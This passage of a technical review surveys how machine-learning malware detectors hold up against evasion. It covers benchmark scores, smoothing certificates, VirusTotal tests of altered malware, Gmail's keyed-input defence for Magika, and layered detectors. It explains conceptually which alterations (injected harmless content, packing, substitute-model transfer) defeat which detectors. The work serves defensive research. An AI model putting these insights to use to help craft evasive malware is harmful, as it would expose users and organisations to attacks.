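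This average gives most of its weight to large changes. If the largest change were 5 MB, all changes of up to 4,096 bytes would take up less than 0.1% of the horizontal axis. A detector could miss every file with a change that small, catch everything else and still score above 0.99. The score therefore mainly measures resistance to large amounts of added harmless content, and the curve is a better guide to smaller changes.

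### Similar accuracy, different robustness

The table shows the results for the six conventional detectors. The accuracy column gives the F1 score on unaltered test files. This score reflects both missed malware and false alarms.

| Detector | Input | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Hand-designed features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Coull network | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.79 |
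| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | First 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | Greyscale picture | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| AvastConv | First 500 KB | 0.78 | 0.01 |

About 53% of the recovered programs are malicious, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an F1 score of 0.97 corresponds to catching about 95% of malware, and 0.99 to about 99%. ResNet18 therefore caught about 95% of ordinary malware, but its detection rate averaged 1% over the range of manipulations. Ponte and colleagues found that even the smallest manipulations defeated it. Converting a file into an image puts unrelated bytes next to each other in adjacent rows, so the image lacks the spatial structure that an image classifier is built to recognise.

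MalConv's low score is consistent with its design. It keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so content added anywhere within its 2 MB limit can raise those values. NGramConv pools responses the same way and scored even lower. But this pooling is probably not the whole explanation, because AvastConv averages the responses instead and scored 0.01, although it was already a weak detector.

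Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features make detectors more robust. The EMBER GBDT's score supports this, but the Coull network scored almost as well without such features. The network reads only the first 100 KB of a file, which may have helped it a lot, since much of what GAMMA adds can fall beyond that point. The curves fit this explanation, because the Coull network overtakes the EMBER GBDT only after GAMMA has added a few megabytes.

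NGramConv and AvastConv also limit input length, but their limits are about five times as long, and both scored poorly. EXE-Bench includes each network at only one length, so some of the Coull network's advantage could also come from its layers. Training the same network with several input lengths would show how much the limit matters.

### How smoothing protects a detector

A certificate is a proof that a small enough change cannot reverse a smoothed detector's verdict. EXE-Bench includes two forms of smoothing, which differ in how they produce the votes.

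In randomised smoothing, the detector classifies many copies of a file, each with different bytes deleted or masked at random, and takes a vote. A small change to the file will be absent from many of the copies, so it can affect only a limited share of the votes. The certificate of robustness is statistical because it depends on a sample of the possible copies. Ponte and colleagues estimate that certifying the versions of the method that use random deletion would take about 4,000 copies per file. They used 100, so they could take a vote but could not issue certificates.

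De-randomised smoothing divides the file into chunks and classifies each one separately. Suppose $n_m$ chunks vote "malicious" and $n_h$ vote "harmless". An attacker who changes *k* chunks can move at most *k* votes from one side to the other, so the verdict is safe as long as

$$n_m - k > n_h + k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k < \frac{n_m - n_h}{2}.$$

If 10 of 12 chunks vote "malicious", for example, the verdict will survive any change confined to three of them.

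This calculation assumes that the number of chunks stays the same and that no content moves between chunks. Large additions increase the number of chunks. A 512 KB program divided into 32 KB chunks has 16 votes, and 1 MB of added content brings 32 more. If the new chunks all look harmless, they will outvote the original program 32 to 16, even though none of its bytes have changed. The certificate is still correct, but it does not cover such an attack.

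Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply randomised smoothing to the 2,381 EMBER features instead of a file's bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of each file's features. In each copy, they set a fifth of the groups to zero and add noise to some of the remaining features, then take a majority vote over the copies. Their certificate covers changes to features, so it does not translate directly into a number of changed bytes. A single large addition to a file could alter all 616 features that depend directly on its bytes, and these would be spread over at least a quarter of the groups.

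Their training method could also cause false alarms. They add altered copies of malicious files to the training set but leave the harmless files unaltered, so the classifier may learn to treat zeroed groups as a sign of malware. In use, every file it classifies has zeroed groups, so a majority for "malicious" could partly result from the defence itself. A high detection rate on altered malware would therefore be weak evidence that the defence works without the false-alarm rate on harmless files put through the same process.

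### Smoothed detectors in EXE-Bench

Ponte and colleagues could not attack the smoothed detectors directly because this would have taken too much computing power. They saved every file they had made against the six conventional detectors, including those that failed to fool their source model, and ran each file on every other detector. The smoothed detectors' robustness scores in the table are based only on these transferred files.

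| Version | MalConv | Coull network | NGramConv | AvastConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Random deletion | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Random masking | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fixed-size chunks | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of chunks | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Chunks from random places | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Chunks in sequence | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

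All the smoothed versions of MalConv and the Coull network scored lower than the originals, even though only the originals were also tested against attacks designed for them. Smoothing usually improved the scores of NGramConv and AvastConv, but never to above 0.19, and these improvements might shrink or disappear if the smoothed versions were attacked directly.

Ponte and colleagues suggest that GAMMA fills many of the partial views with content from harmless programs, so the detector classifies those views as harmless and their votes count toward the wrong verdict. For the Coull network, losing the protection of the 100 KB limit may also contribute. Ponte and colleagues cut files to that length for random deletion and masking, while methods that divide the whole file into chunks can include content past the limit. The chunk-based versions scored 0.45 to 0.58, compared with 0.61 and 0.62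 for the versions that cut the files.

However, the 0.62 for random masking is not a reliable sign of robustness, because that version had an F1 score of only 0.67 on unaltered files. A detector that called every file in the same mix of programs malicious would score about 0.70 on F1 and a perfect 1 on robustness. Without a fixed false-alarm rate, a detector can appear robust because it flags too many files.

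The results show that certified protection against small changes may be of little use against large additions. They are consistent with the published certificates, since GAMMA's changes can be far larger than those a certificate covers.

### What the replay test shows about transfer

The smoothed versions of MalConv give strong evidence that altered files can evade detectors they were not made for. Their F1 scores on unaltered files were 0.92 to 0.96. Even a score of 0.92 requires catching at least 85% of malware, so ordinary mistakes cannot explain their average detection rates of 5% to 14% on the altered files.

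Files made against the original MalConv cannot explain the smoothed versions' low scores either. This can be shown with a rough calculation, assuming that each of the six conventional detectors supplied an equal share of the altered files at every size. The highest-scoring smoothed MalConv scored 0.14, so it missed 86% of the files. Files made against the original MalConv could account for at most 17 of those 86 percentage points. The other 69 points must come from files made against the other five detectors, which make up 83% of the total. The smoothed version must therefore have missed at least 83% of those files (69/83), even though the five detectors included decision trees and an image classifier.

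Injected harmless content probably caused most of these misses, because the score weights large changes so heavily. Song and colleagues also found high transfer when they added harmless content. By contrast, Suciu and colleagues found near-zero transfer when they used up to 10,000 bytes chosen with a gradient.

But a miss in the replay test does not always count as transfer, because the replayed files include failed attempts. A file that failed to evade the EMBER GBDT might still evade a smoothed MalConv because it contains several megabytes of harmless content. If so, the choice of source model may hardly matter, and randomly chosen content might work just as well. Testing this would require a transfer rate for each pair of detectors, counting only files that evaded the source detector, and a control with the same amount of randomly chosen harmless content.

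The missing pair rates also make the EMBER GBDT's score of 0.80 hard to interpret. If EXE-Bench pools direct and replayed attacks in equal shares, only a sixth of the files used for that score were made against the GBDT. The GBDT could then miss all of those files and still score 0.80 by catching 96% of the rest. The score is also compatible with the high transfer from MalConv that Song and colleagues reported, because an 80% miss rate on the files made against MalConv would lower the score by only 0.13.

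The score does set bounds on average transfer. Under the same assumption of equal shares, the EMBER GBDT missed at most 24% of the files made against the other five detectors. The smoothed MalConv with random deletion missed at least 83% of the files made against designs other than its own. The two detectors were tested on much the same files, so transfer in EXE-Bench depended heavily on the target detector.

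### Why 0.80 is not a general measure of safety

Other attacks have evaded similar decision trees much more often. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports tests of six configurations of existing attack tools against a set of trees trained on EMBER's 2018 files. The tests used two collections of malware. In one, 98.4% of the 18,750 programs that the trees originally detected had an altered version that evaded detection. In the other, 92.2% of the 25,204 originally detected programs did.

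Several differences from EXE-Bench help explain the higher rates. The researchers selected the best altered version of each program, so an attack counted as a success if any configuration worked. Their threshold was meant to keep false alarms below 0.1%, which makes evasion easier than the 1% limit in EXE-Bench does. They did not check that the altered files still ran. The trees also caught only 42% of the unaltered malware in one collection and 73% in the other. The success rates exclude the programs that the trees missed before alteration, but many of the rest may have scored close to the threshold.

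Hand-designed features have other weaknesses. Vieira and colleagues found that detectors based on EMBER features became much less accurate on a collection with many obfuscated files. Adding such files to the training data made the detectors do worse on SOREL-20M. EXE-Bench does not test packed programs or obfuscation. It also has no adversarially trained models, which Ponte and colleagues left out because training them takes too long.

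The random division of files also limits the benchmark, because a detector can train on programs from the same weeks as its test files, and even on near-copies of them. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) removed 79.8% of the malware in BODMAS when they kept only one file from each group with identical executable sections. EMBER may contain fewer near-copies, but Ponte and colleagues do not describe removing them.

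The 5,000 programs used to test robustness came from the same random test set used to measure accuracy. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that this set favours the detectors, which are best at detecting malware from the period it covers. On unaltered files from 2019 to 2022, the average F1 score fell to 0.78 for the EMBER GBDT, 0.67 for the Coull network and 0.52 for both MalConv and ResNet18. Nobody designed these files to evade the benchmark's detectors, so the drop shows the effect of newer data and a different source. EXE-Bench does not test altered versions of the newer malware.

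The dates are also uncertain, because Ponte and colleagues relied on the compilation times recorded in the files. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) applied a strict test for implausible times to EMBER2024's training files, and it flagged 45% of the malicious Windows programs and 24% of the harmless ones. Ponte and colleagues discarded obvious errors, and mixing up dates within 2019–2022 should have little effect on an average over all those years, but the F1 scores for individual periods are less reliable.

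### Malware that every product first missed

EMBER2024's challenge set tests robustness with files that had already escaped detection, rather than with malware altered by researchers. Joyce and colleagues collected files submitted to VirusTotal over 64 weeks and selected those that none of its roughly 70 products flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged when VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later.

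The set has 6,315 files. Raff and Kapoor count 4,868 Windows programs, and the rest are Android, Linux and PDF files. Joyce and colleagues' Windows counts add up to 4,844, but only 4,868 agrees with the published total.

Joyce and colleagues tested boosted trees trained on 2.34 million Windows files. The challenge set contains only malware, so they added the harmless Windows files from the ordinary test set.

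| Test on Windows files | Malicious | Harmless | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 270,000 | 270,000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Challenge set | 4,868 | 270,000 | 0.966 | 0.635 |

The ROC area is the AUC introduced earlier. The precision-recall area summarises how precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, changes as a detector catches more malware.

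Malware makes up half of the ordinary test set but only

$$\frac{4{,}868}{4{,}868 + 270{,}000} \approx 1.8\%$$

of the challenge test. This lowers precision even if the malware is no harder to detect. Suppose a detector catches 94% of malware and flags 1% of harmless files. In the ordinary test set it would flag 253,800 malicious and 2,700 harmless files, for a precision of 99%. In the challenge test it would flag about 4,580 malicious files and the same 2,700 harmless ones, and precision would fall to 63%.

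The ROC area does not depend on the share of malware, so its fall from 0.998 to 0.966 means the challenge files are harder to classify. The chance that a malicious file scores below a harmless one (one minus the ROC area) rose from about 0.2% to 3.4%, or roughly nineteenfold. The drop in ROC area looks small because both values are close to 1.

### Separating rarity from difficulty

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes to the drop in the precision-recall area. Assume that the scores of malicious and harmless files follow bell curves of equal width, with their centres *d* widths apart. The ROC area is then

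$$\text{ROC area} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The published ROC areas imply that *d* is about 4.1 for the ordinary malware and 2.6 for the challenge files. From these values and the share of malware, one can calculate the precision at every detection rate and thus the area.

| Malware in the test | Area if half the files are malicious | Area if 1.8% are malicious |
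|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test malware | 0.998 (published: 0.998) | About 0.95 |
| Challenge set | About 0.97 | About 0.60 (published: 0.635) |

In this model, rarity or difficulty alone would cause only a modest drop, but together they cause a large one. When malware is rare, even a small overlap between the scores of malicious and harmless files produces many false alarms for each correct detection. The model comes close to both published values, although it assumes that scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not.

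Another experiment by Joyce and colleagues supports the conclusion that the rarity of malware in the test does not by itself explain the low score on the challenge set. They tested a detector on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from its training data, together with 303,000 harmless files. Malware made up 0.9% of the files, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90. In a challenge-set test that also included all file formats, malware made up 2.0% of the files and the area was 0.57. Unfamiliar families were therefore much easier to detect than the challenge files, even though they made up a smaller share of the test.

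The low share of malware in the challenge test is consistent with practice, where most programs on a computer are harmless. The test has about one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), a plan for a study of EMBER2024, proposes repeating its tests at almost exactly the same ratio, citing an earlier study that considered this close to what companies see on their computers.

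The baseline might do worse on challenge files that are newer than its training data. Raff and Kapoor report that only 605 of the 4,868 Windows programs first appeared after the training period. The harmless test files all come from the 12 weeks after that period. Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates of challenge files from the training set only if both files came from the same week, so some close relatives from other weeks may remain.

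### Real evasion without a transfer test

The challenge files evaded real products, and they often evade the baseline too. But they cannot show that an alteration made against one detector also fools another, because nobody knows which detectors, if any, the files' creators tested them against, and the set has no pairs of original and altered files.

The products may have missed a file because its creator altered it to escape detection, or because it was new and they had no signature for it yet. Later detection does not show which explanation is right, since vendors may have added a signature or changed their labels after receiving more information. The 70 misses are also not independent tests, because some products share technology or data.

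Because of how Joyce and colleagues chose the files, the set is a sample of malware that escaped all the products for a limited time, not of all evasive malware. It excludes malware that every product continued to miss, because the labelling rules would count such files as harmless. It also excludes malware that even one product caught at first.

A detector that struggles with these files may still be hard to fool with attack tools. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that the released EMBER2024 model was harder to evade than the 2018 trees. It detected 97.6% of the malware in the collection before any alteration, compared with 42.1% for the 2018 trees, and the tools had relatively little success against it. EMBER2024's training set is over four times as large as the labelled part of the 2018 one, but its files are also newer and its features more detailed,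 so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone.

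## Commercial antivirus and a production email system

Files altered to fool a research model also evade some commercial antivirus products. In a test of 200 malicious programs on VirusTotal, an attack on the EMBER GBDT reduced the average number of products that detected a program from 46.6 to 34.5. Adding random bytes to the same programs caused a drop nearly half as large. Later studies of a model in Gmail and of research detectors with several layers found that much of a system's protection can depend on something the attacker does not know, such as a key or a set of rules.

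### Altered malware on VirusTotal

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, altered one sample of the Petya ransomware by adding content from harmless programs, chosen to evade a decision-tree model. On VirusTotal, 59 products detected the original and 40 detected the altered version. The researchers present this as an illustration, and one sample cannot show how often such a change succeeds. Petya was also notorious, so many products probably had an exact fingerprint of the file, which any change would defeat. The researchers report no comparison with a version containing random bytes, so it is unclear how many of the 19 lost detections depended on the choice of content.

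*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) describes an earlier, larger test by the same group that included a control of this kind. The researchers made two altered versions of each of 200 malicious files. One contained content from harmless programs, selected to evade the EMBER GBDT, and the other contained 50 KB of random bytes. VirusTotal had 70 antivirus products at the time.

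| Version of the file | Average number of products that detected it |
|---|---|
| Original | 46.6 |
| With random bytes | 40.8 |
| With selected harmless content | 34.5 |

The selected content removed 26% of the original detections on average, compared with 32% for the Petya sample. The random bytes removed 12% on average. Chance in the choice of files cannot explain the difference between the selected-content and random-byte versions. Even if the two versions had come from separate samples of 200 files, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 4 to 9 products.

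However, the amount of added content might explain part of the difference. In other tests against the same model, the selected content averaged between 356 KB and 1.2 MB, at least seven times the 50 KB of random bytes. A transfer rate also can't be calculated from these results, because the paper does not report how many of the 200 altered files fooled the EMBER GBDT. In the other tests, the model detected between 14% and 57% of the altered files, depending on the settings.

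The 70 products behind these averages also differ widely from one another. The paper gives separate results for nine unnamed products, all from a 2019 industry ranking of security software. The table shows the drop in each product's detection rate in percentage points, sorted from largest to smallest by the drop that selected content caused.

| Product | Originals detected | Loss with selected harmless content | Loss with random bytes |
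|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 93.5% | 63 points | 8 points |
| AV9 | 67% | 50.5 points | 12.5 points |
| AV3 | 85% | 41.5 points | 39 points |
| AV7 | 83.5% | 31 points | 29 points |
| AV4 | 84% | 21 points | 0.5 points |
| AV2 | 85% | 17 points | 7 points |
| AV8 | 76.5% | 16 points | 5 points |
| AV6 | 83.5% | 14 points | 1 point |
| AV5 | 83.5% | 10.5 points | 4.5 points |

The nine products lost more detections to selected content than to random bytes, and AV1 and AV9 account for 59% of the difference. The researchers suggest that some of the products use static machine-learning detectors, which would make them vulnerable to the same content as the EMBER GBDT. This explanation fits AV1 and AV9, but not AV3 and AV7, which lost nearly as many detections to random bytes as to selected content. Those two may have relied on fingerprints or on rules that stop working when a file changes. *SLIFER*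 (2024), a study of a layered research detector, found that some public rules apply only to files below a certain size, so adding enough content of any sort disables them.

These losses are larger than the transfer of under 7% that Song and colleagues found between research models and three commercial products. Their tool removed every change not needed to fool the source model, whereas each file in the VirusTotal tests probably still contained several hundred kilobytes of added content.

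### Limits of VirusTotal counts

A drop of 19 detections may reflect fewer than 19 independent failures, because some engines' verdicts are strongly correlated. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues scanned 14,423 Windows files on VirusTotal every day for more than a year and compared the verdicts of 65 engines. Six engines (BitDefender, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, MicroWorld-eScan and ESET-NOD32) agreed closely enough to form a single group. If engines like these share a component, one change that defeats it could remove several detections at once. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating strongly correlated engines as "redundant votes" and giving each less weight. Neither VirusTotal test made this adjustment. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2021), which draws on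 25 million VirusTotal reports from more than a decade, notes that researchers still know little about how such groups arise.

Engines also change their verdicts on files that nobody has altered. In Zhu and colleagues' data, for more than 90% of the files, at least one engine changed its verdict during the year, and engines reversed more than half of all changes the next day. Some engines gave different verdicts on the same file without any recorded update. A before-and-after comparison is therefore more reliable if the researchers scan both versions at about the same time. Averaging over 200 files should also cancel much of this random variation, but the Petya test had no such average.

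Results on VirusTotal may not match those of the products that customers install. VirusTotal says that vendors often configure their engines differently for the service, for example with more aggressive detection rules or test versions of new signatures. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 engines with their desktop versions on two sets of 60 disguised ransomware files. For every engine, the two versions' results differed on some files, on average 25% of one set and 29% of the other. For 25 engines, the VirusTotal version detected more malware. Most of the desktop versions were more cautious and raised fewer false alarms.

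The gap between the desktop products and their VirusTotal versions narrowed when Zhu and colleagues connected the desktop versions to the internet, which let the products consult their vendors' servers. The percentages may not apply to malware in general, because all 120 ransomware files came from four original programs. An earlier study of phishing websites found the opposite, with the VirusTotal versions detecting less. The 40 detections of the altered Petya sample could therefore overstate or understate how many installed products would have caught it. Some installed products also monitor programs as they run, and might have stopped the ransomware even if their scanners missed it.

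### Installed antivirus products in 2018

An older study, *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), tested four installed antivirus products directly and compared them with two models trained on about two million files. One model was MalConv, and the other used n-grams, which are short sequences of bytes. The products' licences prohibited naming them.

In the main test, they took 1,000 malicious files and made up to ten small random changes to each, such as renaming a section or adding an unused import, stopping as soon as the detector missed the file. They also compressed a much larger set of malicious and harmless files with UPX, a common packing program.

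| Detector | Malware detected, unaltered | Harmless files flagged, unaltered | Files that evaded after small changes | Malware detected, packed | Harmless files flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 7.9% | 3 | 95.0% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 9.3% | 20 | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| AV1 | 99.5% | 5.7% | 783 | 60.8% | 3.0% |
| AV2 | 64.9% | 0.6% | Between 130 and 783 | 56.5% | 0.7% |
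| AV3 | 80.5% | 1.5% | 130 | 57.6% | 0.9% |
| AV4 | 91.9% | 6.2% | 215 | 95.2% | 6.6% |

(AV1 to AV4 here are not the products with the same labels in the VirusTotal table.)

The evasion counts exclude files that a detector missed from the start. If the 1,000 files resembled the rest of the test set, AV3 originally detected about 805 of them and lost 16% of those detections, while AV1 lost 79% of its own. Because no source model guided the changes, these percentages show how easily a product loses a detection when someone alters a file without aiming at any weakness, rather than how well attacks transfer. They support the explanation that exact signatures caused some of the losses to random bytes on VirusTotal.

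Fleshman and colleagues conclude that learned models can be more robust than antivirus products once a file has been detected. The two models flagged more harmless files than any of the products, which may explain some of their advantage over AV2 and AV3. It probably explains much less of AV1's losses, since AV1's false-alarm rate was fairly close to theirs. The researchers avoided products that advertised machine learning as their main method, and switched off any cloud feature that could upload their files. Their results are therefore a poor guide to current products, many of which combine rules with learned models.

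MalConv's resistance applies only to changes not designed to evade it, since Suciu and colleagues often evaded it with bytes chosen using its gradient.

The learned models did less well on packed files. They still caught most packed malware, but also flagged 25% and 32% of packed harmless files. Most of the packed files in their training data were malicious, so the models had probably learned to treat packing itself as suspicious. AV1 and AV3 missed much more of the packed malware but flagged few harmless files. AV4 did well on both malware and harmless files, probably because it could unpack them before scanning.

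One experiment by Fleshman and colleagues comes closer to a transfer test. For each of 40,000 malicious files, they queried the n-gram model to find a region of at most 2 KB that seemed important to its verdict, then overwrote that region. Only 0.13% of the altered files evaded the n-gram model, and MalConv's detection rate hardly changed, but all four products detected fewer files. Overwriting these regions also affected the products more than overwriting random ones, so the products and the n-gram model seem to depend on some of the same parts of a file.

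The products' losses in detection are weak evidence of the transfer rate, because only 0.13% of the altered files, about 52, had fooled the source model. Overwriting part of a program can also break it, and the researchers did not check whether the altered files still worked.

One commercial product, AV4, did better than both models in a test by Fleshman and colleagues. After they inserted malicious code into 13,560 harmless programs, AV4 flagged 33% of them, compared with 19% for MalConv and 15% for the n-gram model. The two models had already flagged most of the programs they detected before the insertion. The insertion raised the share flagged by 22 percentage points for AV4, but by only 1.2 points for MalConv and 0.4 for the n-gram model. The other three products detected almost nothing. Fleshman and colleagues suspect that AV4's vendor had developed a defence against this technique.

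### Magika, Gmail's file-type model

Magika is a Google model that identifies file types but does not detect malware. Gmail uses it to help route attachments to specialised scanners, so if Magika gets a file's type wrong, a malicious attachment may go to the wrong scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, published by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind in October 2025, measures how often altered files cause such errors. These errors are less serious than missed detections because Gmail has other checks that may still stop the file.

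The researchers knew the design of Magika, the deployed model, and could train variants of it, so the study can isolate causes of transfer that the antivirus tests cannot. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The test set had 1,130 files, ten of each of 113 types. Attacks on Magika itself succeeded about 90% of the time with 10 bytes changed. When the researchers used a single substitute model with the same design but a different random seed, the success rate against Magika fell to 35%.

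That 35% is a share of all the test files. If 90% of the altered files fooled the substitute, and every file that fooled the target was among them, the transfer rate was about 39%. These figures might somewhat understate the gap between direct and transferred attacks, because one graph in the study shows a 90% success rate for direct attacks with only five bytes changed.

By comparison, Suciu and colleagues found almost no transfer between two versions of MalConv. Their attack used the gradient once, whereas the attack on Magika recomputed it and tested many changes. Any wrong file type counted as a success against Magika, while an attack on a malware detector has to get malware classified as benign. Either difference could explain why transfer was higher with Magika, and the studies don't show which mattered more.

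Changing the target's design reduced transfer further, as did changing which bytes it read and keeping the new positions secret. But neither measure worked well against an attacker who trained many substitutes and altered each file to fool all of them together. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the attacker's success rate against the model with secret positions rose above 90%.

The researchers also tried to reduce the gradient alignment described earlier by training the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This made attacks that used only the public model less effective, but adding substitutes trained the same way made evasion easier again.

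### A secret key for the input

The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses AES, a standard encryption method, on blocks of 16 bytes. AES normally runs at least ten rounds of scrambling, but this defence runs only one. More rounds would hide the patterns that distinguish file types, and the model's accuracy fell as the researchers added rounds. With one round, accuracy stayed high enough for use in Gmail, and scrambling took less than a microsecond per file.

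An attacker can also train substitutes on scrambled files, but without the key, their inputs will differ from those of Gmail's model. A changed byte that helps fool a substitute may therefore have an unrelated effect on the target. To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 substitutes with different keys and random seeds, then altered files to fool all of them. With 50 bytes changed, 20% of the files fooled the target. Without the defence, 35% had fooled it when the attack used one substitute and changed 10 bytes.

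Some of the 20% may not be transfer. The researchers found that random changes to enough bytes also caused errors, and they suggest that some of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes by the model. However, they used far fewer substitutes in this test than the 4,096 in their largest test of secret byte positions, and using more might have raised the success rate.

The defence also depends on keeping the key secret, because an attacker with both the key and the model could attack the model directly. An attacker who could query the deployed model would not need the key, and direct attacks on the target worked better than transfer in the researchers' tests. Attackers could also change more than 50 bytes, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of effort.

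It is also unclear whether the same defence would work for a malware detector. The researchers think Magika tolerates scrambling because file types differ so much. The differences between malicious and harmless programs can be much subtler, so scrambling might reduce a detector's accuracy more. The researchers did not test the defence on PE malware.

### Detectors with several layers

Security companies describe their products as combinations of rules, static models and behaviour analysis, but keep most of the details secret. Researchers have built their own versions to study how the layers interact. One of these, SLIFER, passes each file through about 2,700 public rules, MalConv, the EMBER GBDT and then a model that classifies the program by its behaviour in an emulator (software that imitates Windows). SLIFER labels a file malicious as soon as any layer flags it.

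The researchers used GAMMA to add content from harmless programs to 1,000 malicious files that the EMBER GBDT had detected. The altered versions of 388 files evaded the GBDT. The full system had detected all 388 originals, so the share of altered versions that it missed is a transfer rate as defined earlier.

| Version of SLIFER | Altered files detected | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 86% | 14% |
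| Without the behaviour model | 76% | 24% |
| Without the rules | 71% | 29% |

The other layers therefore stopped most of the files that had fooled the GBDT. The 14% miss rate, measured on 388 files, has a 95% interval of about 11% to 18%. When the researchers instead added content at the end of the file, 469 files fooled the GBDT and the full system missed 13% of them.

Some of this protection came with more false alarms. On the dataset that supplied the attacked files, the full system flagged 6.4% of harmless files, compared with 0.3% for the GBDT alone. A lower threshold would also have made the GBDT harder to evade, but *SLIFER* does not test the GBDT under attack at the full system's false-alarm rate, so it does not show how much protection the layers add beyond what a lower threshold would provide.

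About half of the files that evaded the full system did so by causing an error in the emulator, because SLIFER treats files that cause errors as harmless. Treating them as malicious would have raised detection of the altered files from 86% to 93%, but it would also have raised the false-alarm rate to 26%, because many harmless programs caused errors too.

The rules contributed more than the behaviour model, partly by accident. Twenty files triggered a rule only after the attack, because the added content matched one. Some of this content came from programs with features that the rules use to identify malware, and one supposedly harmless program may have been malicious. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid such content.

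*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, September 2026), a separate paper from EXE-Bench, tested what happens when the attacker knows parts of the detector. Its detector, OBELISK, has 236 public rules, boosted trees trained on EMBER features, and the same kind of behaviour model as SLIFER. The researchers trained it on about 100,000 files and attacked it with 700 malicious programs. They simulated four attackers. One knew nothing about the system, one knew only the rules, one knew only the static model, and one knew both the rules and the static model.

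In the standard version, the rules stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. These figures describe the rules alone, and later layers could still catch files that got past them. Knowing the static model but not the rules made little difference to the share the rules stopped. Vendors often install their rules on customers' computers, where an attacker may be able to extract them, so they cannot assume the rules will stay secret.

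Ponte and colleagues also report that their "transfer rate" rises as the attacker learns more. They define it as the share of all attacks that fool both the source and the complete system, so it could rise because more attacks fool the source, because more of those that do also fool the complete system, or both.

The study also examines a common way to save time. In the standard version of OBELISK, every file that the rules and the static model do not flag goes to the behaviour model. This takes at least four seconds per file on average, mostly because harmless programs have to pass through every layer. The faster versions use two thresholds. If *p* is the static model's score and $\delta$ is a small number, the system decides as follows:

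$$p \le \delta:\ \text{harmless}, \qquad p \ge 1-\delta:\ \text{malicious}, \qquad \delta < p < 1-\delta:\ \text{send to the behaviour model}.$$

A larger $\delta$ sends fewer files to the slow final layer, but it also lets an attacker bypass that layer with a malicious file that scores below $\delta$ on the static model. In the standard version, analysis continues even after a low score from the static model.

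Ponte and colleagues compared 37 versions, each set to flag about 1% of harmless files. The standard version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker. The version that was fastest to train still caught about 96% of unaltered malware, but it was in the least robust group for two reasons. It used the largest $\delta$, about 0.037, so fewer files reached its behaviour model. That model had also trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the earlier layers.

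Among the versions with two thresholds, intermediate values of $\delta$ gave the best robustness. The most robust version with a reduced training set for the behaviour model had an average detection rate on attacked files less than 10 percentage points below that of the standard version. Even failed attacks slowed the systems down, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the behaviour model.

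OBELISK is a research system, so its results do not show how robust any particular product is. A company's product may use many more rules, more training data and a better behaviour model. Ponte and colleagues also excluded files that caused errors during processing, although SLIFER showed how much such files can matter. All the attacks targeted the rules or the static model. None queried the complete system, because waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long. An attacker who could target the whole system might do better, so the measured detection rates are probably too optimistic.

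## Does training on evasive files protect against new ones?

Adversarial training adds altered malware, labelled as malicious, to a detector's training set. It usually protects well against the kind of alteration used in training and less well against other kinds. In one study of a byte-reading network, training on three attacks cut their success rates to between 13% and 21%, but the network still missed about half of the files altered by a tool not used in training.

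In its standard form, adversarial training looks for the model settings θ that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \left[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in P(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\right].$$

Here *x* is a file, *y* its correct label, $\ell$ the loss, and *P(x)* the set of altered versions of *x* that the defender considers. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary files, the second makes it accurate on the altered version of each file with the highest loss, and λ sets the balance between them. *P(x)* is too large to search completely, so the defender runs an attack to find a version with high loss and repeats the attack as the model changes.

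The formula rewards the model only for resisting changes in *P(x)*, and attackers can use others. The value of adversarial training therefore depends on whether it also protects against files made with other methods or made to evade other models.

### Three attacks on a byte-reading network

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues took a MalConv network already trained on about 223,000 Windows programs and trained it further on batches of four unaltered and four altered files. One attack moved blocks of code within the file, one replaced instructions with equivalent ones, and one added bytes at the end. All three used the network's gradient to choose their changes. The researchers altered harmless files as well as malicious ones, which should discourage the network from treating any trace of alteration as a sign of malware.

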